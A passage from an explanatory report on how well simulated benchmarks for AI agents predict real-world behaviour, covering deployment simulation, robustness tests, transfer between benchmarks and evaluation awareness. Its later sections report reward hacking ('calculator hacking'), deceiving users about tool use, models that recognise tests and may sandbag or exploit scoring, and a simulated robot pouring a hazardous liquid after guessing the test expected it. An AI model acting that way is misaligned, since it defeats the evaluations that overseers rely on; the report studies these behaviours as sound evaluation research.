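The real shops have helped show what the simulation lacked. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, this later version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, along with other disruptions. An agent could therefore have done well in the first version without being tested against a dishonest supplier.

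Andon Labs has since moved on to cafes, stores and radio stations. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, company co-founder Petersson (2026) explains how the operating histories of these businesses can become repeatable tests. These tests start from real events, so their builders don't have to guess which problems a business will face. The builders still have to simulate how suppliers and customers would respond if a new agent made a different decision.

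### Predicting behaviour before release

OpenAI has compared predictions from a simulation with results from a deployed system on a much larger scale, though it measured misbehaviour rather than task success. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, appeared in the replies. After the release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

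The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation alone doesn't show excellent transfer, because some types of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and assuming that the common types would stay common would also produce a strong correlation.

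Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simple forecast that assumes no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it wasn't better on average. But it was closer than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation also did much better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, it correctly predicted the direction of 92% of the larger changes, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Realistic conversations therefore seem to matter a lot, at least for predicting these changes.

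The worst error involved "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a model earns its reward) that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again in the simulation, this time on conversations from its own deployment. The original error then splits into two parts:

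forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ actual)

The first part comes from using an older model's conversations, and the second from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as tools that behave differently. The second part caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

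Builders of device benchmarks, which depend even more on simulated tools, could use the same method. They could record the requests and starting states in a real home, replay them in a simulated copy, and compare the agent's results in the two. Since the requests would be the same, any consistent difference would point to the simulator.

The OpenAI results are limited in scope. Williams and colleagues left the coding agent Codex and traffic from companies that use the models through an API out of their main results. They also simulated one reply at a time, whereas an agent that controls a home takes many steps, and a mistake in an early reply can change every later step.

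### Making the simulation less tidy

Another approach is to disturb a benchmark in ways that resemble real use and measure how far scores fall. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) takes 199 single-turn tasks from five tool-use benchmarks and applies 22 types of disturbance, including noisy text, ambiguous tools, misleading descriptions and unreliable tool execution. Scores fall sharply but unevenly, and larger models don't reliably avoid the drop.

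*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) groups such differences similarly, by what the agent observes, what actions it can choose, how the environment responds and what counts as success. The lost commands in the earlier example fall under how the environment responds. A builder can vary one group at a time to find out which matters most.

Results like these can show that an agent is fragile, but they aren't enough to predict its success rate in a real home, which also depends on how often each disturbance happens. If an agent always fails when a command gets lost, losing one command in a thousand will barely lower its success rate, but losing one in ten will lower it a lot.

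In their survey of test environments, Li and colleagues conclude that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that how closely simulations match reality remains under-researched.

### Practice on the same generator

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the same kind of simulation. Such training can teach a skill that would help in any home, such as checking whether a device exists, but it can also teach patterns specific to one task generator. Both raise the benchmark score, but only the general skill is likely to help a user.

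Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HomeBench's 138,917 training instructions. Before this training, the model succeeded on 30.0% of test requests when given four worked examples, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4o. After training, it beat GPT-4o on all five types of request. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on most types, but less than 70% of the time on mixed requests and on feasible requests for several devices.

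Li and colleagues then added two devices that they describe as unseen, beds and pet feeders, and the model did about as well as on the ordinary test. This shows that it could read a new device's functions from the prompt and use them, and hadn't just memorised commands for 15 kinds of device.

But nearly everything else stayed the same. The new requests came from the same builders and used the same command format, including the rule that each infeasible part needs its own `error_input`. Training on thousands of examples teaches that rule very effectively. Li and colleagues also seem to have split the data by instruction rather than by home, so the model may have been trained on other requests from the homes in the main test. Their published code for a living room includes a pet feeder, although their list of 15 device types does not. They may have added it later, but it is also possible that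 pet feeders were not new to the model.

The result is good evidence that the trained model's skill extends to new devices within HomeBench. We can't infer from it how the model would handle casual speech or another manufacturer's commands, which both gave an untrained model trouble in Masood and colleagues' tests.

### From one simulation to another

A stronger test is to train a model in one group's environments and test it on another group's benchmark. Three projects have done this with Qwen3-8B. *EnvScaler* (2026) uses 191 environments that language models wrote as Python programs. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,978 environments built around databases collected from the web. Simia uses a language model to simulate the environment. In the table, BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool calls.

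| Training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | BFCL, multi-turn | 28.9% | 41.9% |
| EnvScaler | τ-bench | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| EnvScaler | ACEBench, agent tasks | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Agent-World | BFCL V4 | 40.4% | 51.4% |
| Agent-World | τ²-Bench, retail | 34.0% | 72.8% |
| Agent-World | MCP-Mark | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| Simia | τ²-Bench, airline and retail | 23.8% | 51.0% |

All of these scores rose, but some of the gains are better evidence of a general skill than others. EnvScaler provides some of the best evidence. It ranked the training environments by how closely their descriptions matched those in BFCL, then trained a smaller model on either the most similar half or the least similar half. The two halves led to almost the same score, well above the untrained model's. This shows that the model didn't need practice on the same topics. But even the least similar environments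 involve calling functions over several steps, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle a very different kind of tool.

Some of the improvement came from training on a stronger model's attempts. EnvScaler's full method first trains Qwen3-8B on a larger model's attempts, then applies reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised its scores by 8.7 points on BFCL, 4.1 on τ-bench and 3.1 on ACEBench, while the full method raised them by 13.0, 6.6 and 12.5. Agent-World also began with training on 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so its gains can't all be credited to reinforcement learning in its environments.

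An average can also hide losses. Agent-World's improvement on BFCL came largely from web search, where its score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, but its score on one set of single-turn calls fell from 90.2% to 83.3%. Dong and colleagues also report that the EnvScaler model did worse than the original Qwen3-8B on two programming benchmarks.

Simia's gain on τ²-Bench is the clearest case of familiarity with the test. Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 examples, which they describe as coming from the same distribution as τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, into 90,000. Training on the original examples alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 23.8% to 35.7%. Training on the expanded set raised it to 49.3%, and reinforcement learning in the simulated environment added only 1.7 points. The simulation was clearly useful for producing more examples, but the original examples already resembled the test.

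Tang and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions. The methods they compared with their own, TRUSTEE, included the reinforcement-learning part of Simia, in which the model is trained using rewards.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-Bench, airline | τ²-Bench, retail | τ²-Bench, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 24.0% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
| EnvScaler | 44.5% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 8.8% |
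| Simia | 2.0% | 38.0% | 35.1% | 3.5% |
| TRUSTEE | 46.4% | 26.0% | 45.6% | 17.5% |

Simia's method raised the airline score by 14 points but lowered all the other scores, and the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell almost to zero. The model may have begun to write its calls in a format that BFCL couldn't read, which would itself suggest that it had learned conventions specific to one benchmark. Tang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and a different set-up might have reduced the losses. Still, the airline result alone would have suggested that the training had worked well.

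The two tables also show why gains from different papers are hard to compare. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 24.0% on τ²-Bench's airline tasks in Tang and colleagues' tests, 16.0% in the Simia paper and 26.5% in the Agent-World paper, possibly because the user simulator or other settings differed. How much a model's score changes after training within one paper is more informative than its final score.

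Most of these benchmarks are themselves simulations, so success on them shows that training can carry over from one simulation to another. MCP-Mark, which uses realistic servers for services such as GitHub and Notion, is closer to real work. Agent-World scores 8.9% on it, a large relative improvement but far below the 53.1% that Dong and colleagues report for GPT-5.2.

The same question will soon apply to SynthDCB, because Zhu and colleagues plan to train small models on generated tasks and have released reference solutions and other records that developers can use for training. Future scores will be easier to interpret if developers disclose such training and report results from a benchmark that someone else built.

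### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it realises it's in a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. They measure it mainly by asking a model whether records of past conversations come from tests or real use, or by looking for signs in its reasoning that it suspects a test while it works.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

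Li and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.

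These values come from models that were told to look for tests, and many of the records were short question-and-answer exercises that are easy to recognise, so the values don't mean that a model suspects a test 89% of the time. The measurement is also sensitive to details unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that produced a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores in one experiment, because conversations with Claude looked more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini.

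How often models remark, unprompted, that they may be in a test varies much more. In 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are minimum rates of test recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They also come from tests of misconduct, which may look more suspicious than routine requests such as dimming a lamp.

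The nearest evidence for physical devices comes from *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark in which models control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn attempts and in 6% of attempts where they controlled the robot step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rarely mentioned that the robot's surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images didn't look like photographs.

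Whether an agent realises that it is being tested matters more for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. An agent that knows a home is simulated still has to work out which function dims the lamp. But if the test is whether it will unlock a door for someone who shouldn't come in, an agent that suspects a test may refuse because it expects somebody to be checking, and then unlock the door in a real home. It may also unlock the door in the test because it believes nobody can get hurt, and then refuse in a real home.

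SayDo gives some reason to think that benchmark scores understate how often deployed models act unsafely. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the attempts in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in half of its attempts, its measured unsafe rate would be 31.5%, compared with 39% without suspicion. However, an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour. The study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one attempt, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing to pour a liquid might be correct, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

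Scores on tests of skill can be misleading because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform or exploit what it knows about the scoring. But a model that honestly attempts an ordinary device command should behave much the same whether or not it thinks the device is real.

A model can recognize a test from clues in the task or in the environment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test records with the institute's own everyday use of a coding agent to separate the two. In a smart-home test, a stranger's request to unlock the door is a clue in the task, and builders can't remove it without removing the test. A 31-room house or a clock that stops while the agent thinks is a clue in the environment, which builders can fix. Starting from real interactions also helps. Williams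 and colleagues found that their simulated conversations aroused suspicion about as often as real ones, and much less often than traditional tests did.

Builders of device benchmarks could measure how real their simulated records look by mixing them with records from real homes and asking models to tell the two apart. If the models couldn't, the simulator could still be wrong about how devices behave.
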